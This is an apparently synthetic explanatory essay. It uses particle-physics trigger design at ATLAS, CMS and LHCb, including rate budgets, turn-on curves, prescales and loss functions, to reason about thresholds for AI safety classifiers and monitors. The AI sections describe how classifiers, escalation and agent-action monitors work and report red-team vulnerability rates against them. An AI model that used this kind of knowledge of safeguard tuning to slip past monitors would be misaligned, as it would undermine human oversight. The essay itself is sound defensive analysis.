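# Particle-Physics Trigger Thresholds as a Model for Setting AI Content-Screening Thresholds

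## What do a collider trigger and an AI content classifier have in common?

A trigger is the real-time filter that decides which particle collisions a physics experiment records. A content classifier is a model that scores an AI system's inputs or outputs for dangerous content, such as instructions for making a weapon. Both reduce something complicated, a spray of particles or a conversation, to a number and act when that number passes a threshold. Physicists have long chosen their thresholds under a hard limit on how much data they can keep, while AI developers have to account for limited computing power, few reviewers, and users who dislike refusals. How useful the physicists' reasoning is to AI developers depends on how similar the two filters are.

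### Collisions and triggers

The Large Hadron Collider, a ring-shaped accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, sends two beams of protons packed into bunches in opposite directions. Inside a detector such as ATLAS, the bunches cross every 25 nanoseconds. *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) defines an event as what happens in one crossing. A crossing typically holds dozens of proton collisions, but physicists use "event" and "collision" more or less interchangeably.

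The raw record of one event takes up about 3 megabytes, so recording forty million events a second would produce about 120 terabytes of data every second. ATLAS's *Introduction to Triggers*, a guide for the experiment's analysts, says that this is too much to read out of the detector, store or process. There would also be little reason to keep it all, because most crossings produce nothing that physicists hope to study.

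The trigger examines each event as it happens and either keeps it or permanently discards it. ATLAS discards around 9,999 of every 10,000 events, according to CERN's *Triggering in ATLAS in Run 3*. In the Symmetry magazine article *LHC physicists can’t save them all*, the ATLAS physicist Tae Min Hong compares a trigger to a motion-sensitive light, which stays off until something sets it off. Triggers often use an energy threshold. One standard ATLAS trigger in 2018 fired on an electron with at least 26 gigaelectronvolts (GeV, the usual unit of particle energy) perpendicular to the beam, provided the electron also passed checks on its identity and surroundings. Other triggers look more like machine learning. *An Automated Bandwidth Division for the LHCb Upgrade Trigger* (Evans, Fitzpatrick and Horswill, 2025) describes a classifier that LHCb, another experiment on the same ring, uses to combine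 several measurements of pairs of particle tracks.

In either case the score is a quick estimate of what the physicist cares about, and sometimes a poor one. ATLAS considers missing transverse momentum, an imbalance that can indicate an invisible particle, to be probably the worst case. One trigger with a nominal threshold of 50 GeV on this quantity caught 85% of events only when the imbalance, as reconstructed later by careful analysis, reached about 150 GeV.

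### Content classifiers

Developers train language models to decline dangerous requests, but people get around this training with prompts called jailbreaks. Classifiers add another layer of defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, describes them as smaller AI systems that detect potentially harmful requests or outputs during an interaction. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) presents a classifier that scores the prompt first, then scores the response in small batches as the model writes it, judging the prompt and response together. A probe is a kind of classifier that needs less computation because it reads internal activations that the guarded model already computes.

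Systems respond to a flag in different ways. The simplest response is a refusal, which Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns programmers can come before any output or partway through an answer. Often a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that certain biology questions put to Claude Opus 5.5 go to the older Opus 5, while attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning are blocked outright. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar pause. If a monitor flags a possible unauthorised action by the Astra model, the user may have to review the action before the task continues.

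A flag can also mean only that an exchange needs a closer look. In the system of Cunningham and colleagues, a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and, instead of refusing any, passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to calling the manager. Sometimes a person takes the closer look. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring of the company's internal work that pages staff who can stop a job, and OpenAI (2025) says it combines automated systems with human review to protect against child sexual abuse material.

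### Counting catches and mistakes

Suppose a classifier sees 100,000 exchanges, of which 100 are truly dangerous. It gives each a score between 0 and 1, and the developer has set the threshold at 0.5. With invented but not outlandish numbers, the result might be:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

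*Efficiency*, which machine learning calls recall, is the share of dangerous exchanges that the classifier flags, here 80%. The 20 it doesn't flag are misses. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Physicists often quote the inverse of this rate, the *rejection factor*, which here is 100. *Prevalence* is the share of all traffic that is dangerous, here 0.1%, and *precision* is the share of flags that are correct, 80 out of 1,079, or about 7.4%. The trigger's version of the table has "wanted" in place of "dangerous" and "saved" in place of "flagged".

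Efficiency and the false-positive rate are each calculated from a single row. Precision is calculated from a column, so it mixes the two kinds of traffic and depends heavily on how common each is. If ten times as many of the 100,000 exchanges were dangerous, the same classifier's precision would rise to about 45% with no change in its efficiency or false-positive rate.

The *flag rate*, the share of all exchanges that the classifier flags, is 1.08%. It is very close to the false-positive rate because nearly all exchanges are harmless, and people tend to use one figure for the other. Cunningham and colleagues report that their finished system flagged 0.05% of queries over a month of real traffic, while Anthropic's public summary gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. These are different quantities, but confusing them makes little difference here. If almost all the traffic was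 harmless, the false-positive rate cannot have been much above 0.05%, so the rejection factor is roughly 2,000 or better. The same reasoning gives the ATLAS trigger a rejection factor of at least about 10,000.

### Sliding the threshold and improving the detector

Now lower the threshold. The classifier might catch 95 of the 100 dangerous exchanges, at the price of flagging 4,995 harmless ones. Raise it well above 0.5 and the count might drop to 50 dangerous exchanges and 100 harmless ones. Each setting gives a pair of numbers, an efficiency and a false-positive rate, and that pair is the operating point. If $s$ is the score and $t$ the threshold, the pair is

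$$\epsilon(t) = P(s > t \mid \text{dangerous}), \qquad f(t) = P(s > t \mid \text{harmless}).$$

As $t$ falls, neither number can go down. Plotting $\epsilon$ against $f$ for every possible $t$ traces a curve from the corner where the classifier flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. Engineers call it the ROC curve, short for receiver operating characteristic. A classifier that scored at random would give the straight diagonal between the corners; a good one bows up towards high efficiency at few false positives. Prevalence, $\pi$, has no effect on the curve. It comes in only with the flag rate, which is

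$$\pi\,\epsilon(t) + (1-\pi)\,f(t).$$

Physicists face the same trade-off. Evans and colleagues use about half a second of real data to plot how LHCb's output rate changes with the thresholds of its two busiest selections. They then use simulated events to plot how the efficiency for one particular decay changes with the same thresholds. Thresholds that are too tight reject nearly all of some wanted decays, but if they are too loose, the trigger passes on more than the next stage can handle.

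They do this for one decay at a time because a filter has a separate efficiency for each kind of thing it is supposed to catch. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports an example of this in Jev, a filter that scores prompts for harmfulness. As Jev's threshold was raised step by step, the number of harmful prompts that still got an answer stayed low across a wide range of thresholds on AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts, because Jev gave nearly all of them very high scores. On the unsafe half of XSTest, another collection, the number climbed substantially. A developer who had tested only on AdvBench would have concluded that the threshold hardly mattered.

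Moving a threshold only picks a different point on a detector's fixed trade-off curve between false alarms and misses. Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5 when it widened its "safety margin", a band of probably innocent requests that the classifiers block anyway. Anthropic acknowledged that the wider margin blocks more benign requests and misses fewer harmful ones. This change does not require the classifiers to be any better at telling the two apart.

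Raising efficiency without adding false positives requires a better detector, usually one that collects more information. At ATLAS, new electronics split each coarse energy reading into ten finer ones. CERN reports that the main first-level electron trigger then passed fewer events per second, while its efficiency rose much more sharply with the electron's energy. The nominal threshold also increased from 22 to 26 GeV, which may explain some of the drop in rate. But a higher threshold alone would shift the rise in efficiency to higher energies without making it steeper.

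Cunningham and colleagues did something comparable when they replaced a pair of classifiers, one reading prompts and one reading responses, with a single classifier that reads each response alongside its prompt. They set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then had people attack them. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, which is less than half the rate. I would not rely on that ratio alone, since the old rate would predict only about four in the second batch, and chance would produce two or fewer about one time in five. The improvement is more believable because the new system also refused less real traffic, 0.038% against 0.073%, though it cost about 50% more to run.

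It is often hard to tell a better detector from a moved threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says the classifier became better at subtle distinctions, and it may well have. But the company also rewrote the rules that define which biology is off limits, and on how much harmful research the classifier catches, it says only that the classifier still "generally" fires on harmful and dual-use research. Without the classifier's efficiency (the share of off-limits requests it catches) before and after the change, measured against the same rules, the 85% drop could reflect a better classifier, a looser threshold or some of each.

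### How the two filters line up

| Collider trigger | AI content screening |
|---|---|
| Signal: the collisions physicists want | Dangerous inputs and outputs |
| Background: all other collisions | Harmless traffic |
| Output rate: events passed on per second | Flag rate: share of exchanges flagged |
| Limit on readout or storage | Limit on compute or reviewers' time |
| A positive is kept | A positive is usually stopped |

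The third row needs a conversion, because an output rate is a number per second and a flag rate is a share. Multiplying the flag rate by the volume of traffic per second gives the number of items flagged per second. LHCb's physicists calculate their output rate the same way.

The last row shows that the two systems treat a positive in opposite ways. This doesn't change the arithmetic of thresholds, so every definition above still applies, but it does change what the errors mean. When a trigger wrongly selects a dull collision, the collision takes up disk space, whereas a chemistry student wrongly flagged by a classifier loses an answer. A trigger's miss is a lost measurement, but a classifier's miss may put a dangerous answer in somebody's hands. These harms are unequal, and physics gives little help in weighing them.

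The reversal also changes what limits the number of positives. A trigger must ration them because each one uses bandwidth. A refusal uses almost no computing resources, but a developer whose classifier refuses too often will exhaust users' patience, which has no fixed capacity and isn't written in any specification. The likeness is much closer when a flag sends the exchange to a larger classifier or a person for further checking. The system then keeps each positive and needs room for it, so flagging too much overloads the next stage, just as it does at LHCb.

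Nobody seems to have published this comparison in either field, so the correspondence set out here is a new proposal. Evans and colleagues come closest to suggesting it. They built software that adjusts sixteen trigger thresholds together under a cap on the output rate, and they remark that their approach "could be well suited to other domains", without saying which. Their software starts from a maximum rate and a list of the decays worth catching, both of which the LHCb collaboration had already settled. An AI developer would have to supply the equivalent of both.

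## How do physicists turn a data-rate limit into a threshold?

Physicists start with the number of events per second that the next stage can handle, then find the threshold that produces that rate. ATLAS had two such limits in Run 3, the LHC's operating period from 2022 to 2026. Particle bunches crossed about 40 million times a second. The trigger's hardware stage, made of custom electronics, passed on at most 100,000 of those events a second. The software stage, running on a computer farm, examined these more closely and kept about 3,000 a second.

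### Where the limits come from

The detector's electronics set the first limit. According to *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3*, they can read out at most 100,000 events a second, and the hardware stage has to decide on each crossing within 2.5 microseconds. Adding computers to later stages would not raise either limit.

Processor time limits the software stage. *The ATLAS Run-3 Trigger Menu* (Cella, 2024) reports that the processor farm has 60,000 cores and takes around 600 milliseconds on average to decide on an event. At 100,000 events a second, 60,000 cores can give each event an average of 0.6 seconds of one core's time, so on these figures the farm has almost no spare capacity at full input. *The ATLAS Trigger System* (Toffolin, 2025) reports that decisions typically arrive within 300 milliseconds. This can be consistent with the 600-millisecond average if a minority of events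 take far longer than the rest.

ATLAS then has to store the accepted events. It compresses each one to under 2 megabytes, so 3,000 events a second produce roughly 6 gigabytes of data a second, and the connection to permanent storage can carry up to 8. Other computers then have to reconstruct the particles in every stored event. ATLAS planned to do this promptly for only about half of the Run 3 events and to process the rest when computers were free.

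This last limit is less fixed than the readout limit, because it depends on how much computing the collaboration pays for and how long it will wait. *Performance of the ATLAS Trigger System in 2015* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2017) reports an average output of 400 events a second in Run 1 and 1,000 in 2015, and attributes the second figure to the plan for offline computing. The readout limit rose only from 75,000 to 100,000 events a second in the same upgrade and then stayed there.

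The software stage can also record more events by storing less about each. For some searches, ATLAS keeps only data on the particles that the trigger reconstructed, about 4.5 kilobytes per event. In 2022 it saved thousands of these records every second, which took up about 25 megabytes per second at peak.

### Filling the budget

Let $B$ be the budget in events per second, $R(t)$ the rate at which events pass a threshold $t$, and $\epsilon(t)$ the efficiency for the events that physicists want. The rule is

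$$\text{choose } t \text{ to maximise } \epsilon(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(t) \le B.$$

With one threshold on one score, lowering $t$ can only raise $\epsilon$ and $R$, so the best threshold is the lowest one that keeps $R$ within the limit. Finding it requires a good prediction of $R$ but no knowledge of $\epsilon$. *Operation of the ATLAS Trigger System in Run 2* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2020) explains how ATLAS makes this prediction. For about an hour, the experiment records a sample of around a million events in which energetic events are deliberately overrepresented. Physicists then run the proposed selections on the sample and correct for the overrepresentation.

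When a selection has several adjustable settings, many combinations give the same rate, so physicists compare their efficiency. *Performance of the ATLAS tau trigger in Run 3 and future prospects* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026) describes an example. A tau is a heavy relative of the electron that usually decays into a narrow spray of particles. Jets, the sprays that quarks and gluons produce, look similar and are far more common. When ATLAS replaced its hardware tau trigger, physicists had to set two numbers controlling how much energy could surround a candidate, plus a cut on a classifier's score. For each energy threshold, they searched for the most efficient combination whose expected rate matched the old trigger's. The new trigger was about 10% more efficient for energetic taus that decay into three charged particles.

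The rule also ties the budget to the false-positive rate. If wanted events occur $r_s$ times a second and all others $r_b$ times, then

$$R(t) = r_s\,\epsilon(t) + r_b\,f(t) \approx r_b\,f(t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f(t) \lesssim \frac{B}{r_b}.$$

The approximation holds because $r_b$ is close to 40 million and $r_s$ is far smaller. The false-positive rate can therefore be at most about 1 in 400 for the hardware stage and about 1 in 13,000 for the two stages together. The same approximation applies to a content classifier's flag rate.

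The trigger's software stage rejects about 97% of the events that the hardware stage sends it. In 2015, ATLAS began requiring muon candidates in one region of the detector to leave a signal in an additional chamber. This cut the trigger rate there by up to 60% while losing only about 2% of real muons, so more than half of the triggers in the worst-affected part of that region had been false.

The approximation is weaker at the end of the chain. Many of the electrons that the software stage records are genuine and come from decays of W and Z bosons, which carry the weak force. Those events are background in a search for a new particle but signal in a measurement of the W boson.

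### Ranking events by likelihood ratio

A budget determines how many background events a trigger can pass, but leaves open which ones. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson settled that question in 1933 with a result now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Write $x$ for everything the trigger measures about an event. The likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{signal})}{p(x \mid \text{background})},$$

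which is how much more often such measurements turn up in signal than in background. The lemma states that no selection with the same false-positive rate has a higher efficiency than one that keeps the events with the largest $\Lambda$.

Suppose events of kind A make up 4% of the signal and 0.1% of the background, while events of kind B make up 4% of the signal and 1% of the background. Keeping either kind adds four percentage points of efficiency, but B uses up ten times as much of the allowed background. If a selection keeps some B events while rejecting some A events, a physicist can replace B events with A events so that the total background stays the same and the signal rises. No such swap remains once every event kept has a higher ratio $\Lambda$ than every event rejected, which means the selection is a threshold on $\Lambda$.

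Physicists don't have to calculate $\Lambda$ itself, because any score that ranks events in the same order gives the same set of choices. A classifier trained in the usual way to estimate the probability that an event is signal approximates that order. Making the signal rarer changes the probabilities but not the order. The guarantee applies only to one specified signal against one specified background. A different signal can require a different order, and simulations that describe either class badly will produce a poor ranking.

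ATLAS identifies electrons with a likelihood score of this kind. For taus, it used three successive neural networks during Run 3, starting in 2022, 2023 and 2025, each of which rejected more jets than the last at the same efficiency. ATLAS used part of this improvement to loosen the cut, raising the intended efficiency for taus with several tracks from 86.5% to 89.5% and then to 92%. *Performance of the ATLAS tau trigger in Run 3 and future prospects* notes that the improvement did not come from network design alone, because the first network was trained on simulations of 2018 conditions and the later ones also received additional measurements.

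### What a higher threshold costs

Many triggers still rely mainly on an energy threshold. ATLAS ran several such triggers for single electrons in 2022, and three of them show how quickly the rate falls as the threshold rises. The last two columns of the table give the calculated share of electrons that would clear each threshold if they came from a W boson, or from an imaginary heavier version of it.

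| Threshold (GeV) | Events recorded per second | Electrons from a W boson (80 GeV) | Electrons from a heavy version (1,000 GeV) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 26 | 186 | 68% | 99.8% |
| 60 | 20 | 0% | 99% |
| 140 | 2 | 0% | 94% |

The calculation assumes the parent particle is at rest and the trigger is perfect. An electron's energy perpendicular to the beam is then at most half the parent's mass $m$, and the share of electrons above a threshold $t$ is $(3c + c^3)/4$, where $c = \sqrt{1 - (2t/m)^2}$. Real W bosons often move sideways, which raises a few of their electrons above 60 GeV.

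Raising the threshold from 26 to 140 GeV would cut the rate by 99%, and a search for the heavy particle would lose only about 6% of its electrons. But the higher threshold would almost end the study of W bosons with this trigger. ATLAS therefore made keeping its single-electron and single-muon thresholds near 25 GeV a main goal in both Run 2 and Run 3, even as the beams grew more intense.

The rates in the table reflect more than the change in threshold, because the 60 and 140 GeV triggers also apply looser identification and don't require the electron to be isolated. ATLAS can be less strict about energetic candidates because they are rare. Strictness still affects the rate considerably. Another trigger, which at an early step checks only that the energy exceeds 300 GeV, records 6 events a second, three times as many as the 140 GeV trigger in the table.

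### The turn-on curve

A perfect trigger with a 15 GeV threshold would miss every electron below 15 GeV and catch every one above it. A real trigger measures energy roughly, so some electrons above the threshold appear to fall short and some below it pass. Plotting efficiency against the true energy, or against the best later estimate of it, gives a rising S-shape called a turn-on curve. *The CMS trigger system* (CMS Collaboration, 2016) reports the curve for a 15 GeV electron threshold in the hardware stage of CMS, the other general-purpose detector at the LHC:

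| Efficiency reached | Energy in the central part (GeV) | Energy in the end parts (GeV) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 16.1 | 19.1 |
| 95% | 22.5 | 27.1 |
| 99% | 28.0 | 34.4 |

If the measurement errors followed a bell curve of width $\sigma$, the efficiency at true energy $E$ would be $\Phi((E - E_{50})/\sigma)$, where $E_{50}$ is the energy at which half the electrons pass and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first two values for the central part imply a $\sigma$ of about 3.9 GeV, which would put the 99% point at 25 GeV. The actual 99% point is 28 GeV, so large underestimates happen more often than they would under a bell curve. This is probably because electrons radiate photons as they cross the detector, which spreads their energy over a wide area, while the trigger added up the energy from only two neighbouring blocks.

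Above the slope, the efficiency curve flattens into a plateau, at 99.95% in the central part. Physicists normally analyse only events from this plateau. Between 16.1 and 22.5 GeV, the efficiency rises by about 7 percentage points per GeV, so a 1 GeV error in the energy calibration would noticeably distort any count of electrons. Above 28 GeV, the same error would hardly matter because less than one percentage point of the rise remains.

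Analysts therefore apply a second, higher threshold to the recorded events. In 2015 the gap was small for electrons, with a trigger threshold of 24 GeV and an analysis threshold of 25 GeV. It was wider for jets, at 360 and 400 GeV, and for missing transverse momentum, at 70 and 180 GeV. A wide gap wastes part of the trigger's allowed data rate on events that most analyses will discard.

### More efficiency for less rate

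Finer energy readings improved the ATLAS hardware electron trigger in Run 3 (Damazio, 2024, *The ATLAS Trigger System*). An electron leaves its energy in a compact patch, whereas a jet usually spreads it more widely. The new electronics let the hardware check how compact the patch is, so it mistakes fewer jets for electrons and can accept more real electrons. ATLAS expected the change to cut the trigger's rate by up to 10,000 events a second, a tenth of the hardware stage's total limit, and to improve efficiency. Physicists could keep the threshold and give the freed capacity to other triggers, or use that capacity to catch more electrons.

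The nominal thresholds, 22 GeV before and 26 GeV after, don't reliably show what changed, because ATLAS changed its labelling convention at the same time. In Run 3, the label gives the energy at which the hardware trigger reaches 50% efficiency. A muon trigger labelled 14 GeV in Run 3 performs like one labelled 20 GeV in Run 2. Comparing efficiencies at equal rates avoids this problem, and ATLAS compared its old and new tau triggers this way.

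### Menus and prescales

An experiment runs many selections at once and records an event if any of them accepts it. The trigger menu lists all the selections and their thresholds. ATLAS's menu had about 1,500 selections in Run 2, when the software stage recorded around 1,200 events a second, so most selections could use only a small fraction of the total. Dividing the total among so many kinds of signal is a separate problem that the rule for a single threshold doesn't solve.

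Primary triggers, such as the 26 GeV electron trigger, collect the events that physicists want to study and normally keep every event that qualifies. Support triggers collect small samples for measuring efficiencies and backgrounds, usually at 0.5 to 1 event a second each. Together, the support triggers accounted for about 15% of the software stage's output in Run 2. ATLAS also prepares backup triggers, which are stricter versions of the primary ones that can take over if a primary trigger's rate or processor use becomes too high. Running a backup all the time takes almost no extra resources, because it selects only events that the primary trigger has already accepted.

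Prescales keep support triggers so small. A prescale of $N$ gives each qualifying event a 1 in $N$ chance of being kept, which cuts the efficiency and the false-positive rate by the same factor. Raising the threshold on a good score is a better way to reduce the data rate because it mostly removes the events least likely to be signal. But it removes every event below the new threshold, while a prescaled trigger still records some of them, and physicists can multiply that count by $N$ to estimate how many there were.

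Prescales also let ATLAS use capacity that becomes free as the beams weaken. A fill, the period during which the LHC collides one load of protons, can last many hours, and the collision rate eventually falls as the protons are used up. Suppose a low-threshold selection would pass 400 events a second at full intensity, but ATLAS can record only 100 of them. The selection starts with a prescale of 4. At half intensity, if its rate falls in proportion, a prescale of 2 still yields 100 events a second, and at quarter intensity ATLAS can keep every event that passes. For this reason, ATLAS waits until late in the fill to turn on some of its triggers for B mesons, which need low thresholds. In Run 3 the wait could be long, because the LHC could hold the collision rate near its peak for up to ten hours.

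In Run 2, experts prepared sets of prescales for different ranges of beam intensity. The control-room software suggested the set that matched the current intensity, and the person on shift confirmed it. ATLAS could switch sets while recording data, but changing a selection algorithm's parameters required starting a new run. CMS also adjusted its hardware-stage thresholds to the beam intensity.

ATLAS has also reduced the number of collisions to avoid raising its thresholds. In 2017 the LHC had to change how it arranged its bunches, which would have raised the number of simultaneous collisions from about 60 to 80 per crossing. Higher thresholds would have kept the trigger within its limits but harmed many analyses, so ATLAS asked the accelerator's operators to limit the collision rate to about four fifths of the peak the LHC could deliver for the first few hours of each run.

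### How the trigger's aim differs from an analyst's

A trigger is designed to keep as many wanted events as possible within its data-rate limit, and making the sample purer than that limit requires has no added benefit. Physicists who later search the recorded data instead want a signal to stand out from chance fluctuations in the background. If a selection leaves an expected $b$ background events, the actual number typically varies by about $\sqrt{b}$ between repetitions of the experiment. A common figure of merit is therefore $s/\sqrt{b}$, where $s$ is the expected number of signal events.

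This measure has a weakness when $b$ is very small, and it also requires a guess at how much signal exists. Giovanni Punzi proposed an alternative in 2003 that avoids both difficulties:

$$\frac{\epsilon}{a/2 + \sqrt{b}},$$

where $a$ is the number of standard deviations that the physicist demands before announcing a signal, often 5. The three aims can lead to three different choices. In this invented example, 100 signal events occur, the trigger has room for about 10,000 events, and $a$ is 5.

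| Selection | Efficiency | Background events | $s/\sqrt{b}$ | Punzi's measure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Loose | 90% | 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Medium | 50% | 400 | 2.5 | 0.022 |
| Very tight | 1% | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.004 |

The trigger's rule leads to the loose selection, Punzi's measure to the medium one, and maximising $s/\sqrt{b}$ to the very tight one, although that selection would probably leave at most one signal event.

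An analyst can tighten a loose selection later, using better measurements and as much computing time as needed, but cannot recover the 99 signal events that the trigger discards under the tight selection. The trigger's sample also has to serve hundreds of analyses, and the signal in some is background in others, so a cut that improved $s/\sqrt{b}$ for one analysis could ruin another.

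## How is one budget shared among many kinds of signal, including unforeseen ones?

LHCb's physicists share the budget among different signals by setting the trigger's thresholds jointly. The experiment mainly studies particles that contain beauty or charm quarks, two of the heavier kinds of quark. These particles decay in many ways, and each decay the physicists want to study is called a channel. Loosening a threshold for one channel leaves less output for the others, so the physicists calculate how much of each channel the trigger loses, add up the losses, and look for the thresholds that make the total smallest.

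### LHCb's bandwidth division

The first stage of LHCb's trigger runs on about 500 graphics processors and cuts 30 million events a second to about 1 million. It passes those events to a disk buffer, and a second stage examines them more thoroughly, sometimes weeks later. The LHC collides protons for only about half of its operating time, so the second stage can keep up by processing events at about half the rate the first stage passes them on. If the first stage passed on much more than a million events a second, the buffer would eventually fill.

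The 16 thresholds that Evans and colleagues tune together control 35 selections, and their software judges each set of thresholds by its effect on 80 channels. The calculation has four parts:

1. The software applies a trial set of thresholds to 9 million real events, taken almost without selection, and works out the output rate. An event that passes five selections counts once, because it takes up one place in the buffer.
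2. It applies the same thresholds to simulated events, about 100,000 for each channel, to find each channel's efficiency $\epsilon_i$.
3. For one channel at a time, it searches for the thresholds that would suit that channel alone. The efficiency they give is $\epsilon_i^{\max}$, the most that the channel could get if it had the whole budget to itself.
4. It then searches for the single set of thresholds that minimises the loss over all 80 channels.

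The loss is

$$L = \sum_i \omega_i \left(1 - \frac{\epsilon_i}{\epsilon_i^{\max}}\right)^2,$$

where $\omega_i$ is the weight of channel $i$, usually 1. The ratio $\epsilon_i/\epsilon_i^{\max}$ is the channel's retention.

If the output rate $R$ exceeds the limit $B$, the software multiplies every channel's efficiency by $B/R$. With a limit of 1 million events a second, for example, an output rate of 1.25 million reduces every efficiency by a fifth. Exceeding the limit therefore helps only if efficiency rises by a larger proportion than the rate does. It normally rises by less. When LHCb raised the limit by half, from 0.8 to 1.2 million events a second, average efficiency rose by only about 30%.

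Sixteen thresholds allow too many combinations to try them all. The software follows the slope of the loss downhill with Adam, an algorithm also widely used to train neural networks, and restarts partway through in case it has settled in a poor spot. It then rounds the thresholds to a grid, because finer adjustments would only fit random noise in the samples. A genetic algorithm, which breeds new settings from the best earlier ones, ran about 30% faster and gave more consistent results, but those results were slightly worse on average. Evans and colleagues preferred Adam partly because it can start from the previous thresholds, so a small change in the rate limit doesn't produce a very different trigger.

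### Why the loss favours an even spread

Squaring makes one large loss count for more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. Two channels that each lose 20% of what they could have had contribute 0.04 each, or 0.08 together. If one loses 40% and the other loses nothing, the total is 0.16.

Dividing by $\epsilon_i^{\max}$ puts easy and difficult channels on the same scale. Some decays are hard to catch even with the entire budget. If the loss measured the shortfall from 100%, a channel with a ceiling of 60% would always contribute at least 0.16, and the search would keep allocating rate to it even near that ceiling. Division also makes each percentage point count for more where the ceiling is low. Six extra points are a tenth of the maximum for a channel with a ceiling of 60%, but only about a sixteenth for one with a ceiling of 95%. In *Design and performance of the LHCb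 trigger and full real-time reconstruction*, Aaij, Akar and colleagues (2019) describe the same loss in an earlier version of the trigger and say its purpose is to prioritize improving an inefficient channel over an equal improvement to an efficient one.

With a limit of 1 million events a second, average retention was 97% for electroweak channels (those involving W and Z bosons), 93% for beauty, 90% for semileptonic decays, which produce an electron or muon along with other particles, and 79% for charm. Charm had the lowest retention because its decays are very common and their products have little momentum, so each gain in efficiency uses more of the budget. The search weighs a channel's gain against the others' losses, so retention is even only when channels use about the same amount of the budget to catch.

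Individual channels can do much worse than these averages. One decay in LHCb's list produces two photons and no charged tracks, so only the calorimeter can trigger on it. Selecting another lets in a lot of background for little signal. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the software naturally disfavours channels like these. This can happen because a channel adds at most 1 to the loss, even if the trigger catches none of it, and 25 other channels each losing 20% would add just as much. A channel that must not be lost therefore has to be protected separately, and LHCb does keep one group of selections at a fixed rate, outside the optimisation.

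The tuned thresholds raised average efficiency by about 30% for beauty channels and 70% for charm and semileptonic ones, compared with hand-set thresholds. They also saved 200,000 events a second, a fifth of the budget. The hand-set thresholds were defaults from before the software existed, so some of this gain may reflect how rough they were.

### Three kinds of harm

An AI developer who can flag only a fixed number of exchanges has a similar problem. Suppose a developer screens for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and can choose between two plans that flag the same number of exchanges. All the efficiencies here are invented.

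| Category | Best achievable | Plan A | Plan B | Loss under A | Loss under B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biological weapons | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Cyberattacks | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Fraud | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Total | | | | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Plan A catches as many biological requests as possible, but only half the achievable number in each of the other two categories. Plan B catches 80% of the achievable number in all three. If the categories are weighted equally, Plan B is clearly better.

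If biological weapons get a weight of $\omega$ and the other categories stay at 1, plan A's loss is still 0.50, because it loses nothing in that category, while plan B's becomes $0.04\,\omega + 0.08$. Plan A is better only if $\omega$ is above 10.5. Many people would think that a miss involving a biological weapon is far more than ten times as bad as one involving fraud, and would choose A. The optimiser can't determine the right weight, so people have to set it before they run the software, as the LHCb collaboration does.

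Squaring is also a value judgement, because it builds in a preference for evenness across categories. Suppose the developer instead wants to minimise weighted misses, where each weight reflects how common a category is and how much damage a miss does. Plan B catches 19 percentage points less of the biological category than plan A, but 24 points more of the cyberattacks and 18 more of the fraud. Plan A is then better if $\omega$ exceeds 42/19, or about 2.2. Dividing by the best achievable efficiency, without squaring, would raise this break-even weight only to 3. Squaring accounts for the rest of the gap between 2.2 and 10.5.

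That preference makes sense for an experiment, because a research group can still make its measurement with 80% of its decays but not with none. The preference is harder to justify for dangerous answers, since each one can do its own damage however well the classifier performs elsewhere. For a developer, weighted misses look like the better starting point.

Equal weights aren't neutral either, because their effect depends on how the developer divides the categories. If the developer split biological weapons into 11 subcategories with the same efficiencies, each with a weight of 1, plan B's loss would rise to 0.52 and plan A would have the lower loss. Evans and colleagues describe the same effect at LHCb, where adding channels that rely on a particular selection makes the software loosen that selection.

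Retention can also make a poor classifier look good. Plan B retains 80% of the fraud that the classifier could catch, yet 52% of all fraud gets through. Physicists may have to accept a low maximum efficiency because of how a detector works, but AI developers can often raise the maximum by training a better classifier. Developers would therefore need to look at the plain efficiency as well.

### Signals nobody has described

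Every term in LHCb's loss refers to a decay that someone thought of and simulated. A new particle might decay in a way that no selection covers, and the trigger would then permanently discard the evidence. *GELATO* (Sugizaki, 2025) raises the possibility that the LHC has found no physics beyond the established theory partly because standard triggers miss it.

ATLAS and CMS have responded with anomaly-detection triggers, which save events that look unlike ordinary collisions. Most are based on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. Emami, Tosciri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC*, use a small example. Their network takes in 25 numbers, which give the momentum and direction of up to eight jets and how crowded the event is, and squeezes them down to two. The anomaly score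 is the average squared error of the reconstruction,

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{j=1}^{25} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2,$$

where $x_j$ is an input and $\hat{x}_j$ is the network's attempt to reproduce it. Training uses almost entirely ordinary collisions, so the network learns to rebuild those well. It usually does worse on an event with an unfamiliar pattern, which therefore gets a high score.

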